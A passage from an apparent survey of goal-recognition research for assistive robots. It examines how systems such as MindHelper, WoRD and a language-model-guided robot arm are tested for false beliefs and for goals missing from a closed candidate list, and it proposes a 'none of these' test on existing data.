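The last test needs games in which the right response is to say nothing. *MindHelper* (2026) provides a model, a simulated robot that watches people who may have false beliefs or unstated goals. The robot stays silent if a false belief doesn't matter and steps in only when the belief or unstated goal stops the person from making progress, so it can't succeed by interrupting everyone. In the block game, a misread card doesn't stop anyone from building RED, so the assistant should instead speak up when the mistake leads to a result that the partner would probably reject.

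### Which tests researchers have run

The most thorough published tests, including the WoRD experiments, concern the first kind of error. In another of these tests, Elhadad and colleagues simulated travellers who always took a preferred route among equally short ones. Their recogniser learned these habits from examples and identified the goal perfectly when given the first 20–40% of a journey. A recogniser that ignored habits scored only 0.3–0.5 on F₁, a measure that combines precision with the share of true cases found. But their recogniser picks the goal whose learned behaviour is closest to what it observes, and they leave calibrated probabilities to future work, so their results can't show whether it can detect when its answer is likely to be wrong.

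The closest tests for missing goals are WoRD's and the one in the 2018 study of a robot arm that learned less from corrections it couldn't explain. Ghose and colleagues didn't measure whether BALI, the cooking robot that works without a list of recipes, detected when the correct dish was missing from its current candidates.

A newer system does include a "none of these" response. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built a robot arm that helps a person steering it with a joystick. A language model keeps proposing goals, such as opening the oven, and the robot compares the person's movements with the movements it would make for each goal. It caps its probability for any goal at 0.95. If the person's movements point away from the robot's movements for all the proposed goals, the robot stops helping and leaves the person in full control.

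This is a sensible fallback, but a weak detector of missing goals. A movement in a random direction has a 50% chance of pointing away from any one goal. With five goals in unrelated directions, it points away from all of them only about 3% of the time, so the robot will usually find some goal that seems to fit. The system also checks whether it has proposed enough goals, using

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed only once) / (all proposals)

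The system stops adding goals when coverage, an estimate of how likely the language model is to repeat an earlier proposal, reaches 0.95. This happens, for example, when only two of 40 proposals appear just once. Coverage can be high even if the model never proposes what the person wants.

Fu and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, 11 of whom preferred it to the three alternatives, including steering without help. The system also inferred goals more accurately than an earlier one based on a language model. But Fu and colleagues don't report how often the robot withheld help, or how often it was right to. The robot also withholds help when it has inferred the right goal but the wrong way of achieving it, so a proper test would have to count those cases separately.

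The other four kinds of error have received less attention. The 2019 demonstration exposed impossible working goals by accident, without a controlled comparison. Elhadad and colleagues tested noisy movements by a simulated robot arm, but Gusmão and colleagues excluded false observations. The main test of CLIPS left out the effect of the assistant's own moves on its belief. Researchers have tested whether systems can detect changed goals in simulated cooking, but BALI's tests assumed that the goal stayed the same. *MindHelper* comes closest to testing for goals based on a false belief.

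### The closed list in current research

Most recognisers would need changes before researchers could run the missing-goal test on them, because researchers still define the problem with a closed list of goals. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues defined recognition of a person's higher-level tasks over a finite set of candidates. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026), which is about producing better test data, also assumes that exactly one of the listed goals is correct. Anschel and Keren make the same assumption for WoRD and call it standard, although their own test shows what can go wrong when it doesn't hold. Ghose and colleagues also observe that research on predicting goals has mostly kept to closed lists.

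Researchers could run a basic missing-goal test on existing data. They could delete the correct goal from the list of candidates in half of Gusmão and colleagues' block-stacking problems, and allow "none of these" as an answer in all of them. This would show how often a recogniser detects that the correct goal is missing and how often it wrongly rejects a list that contains it.
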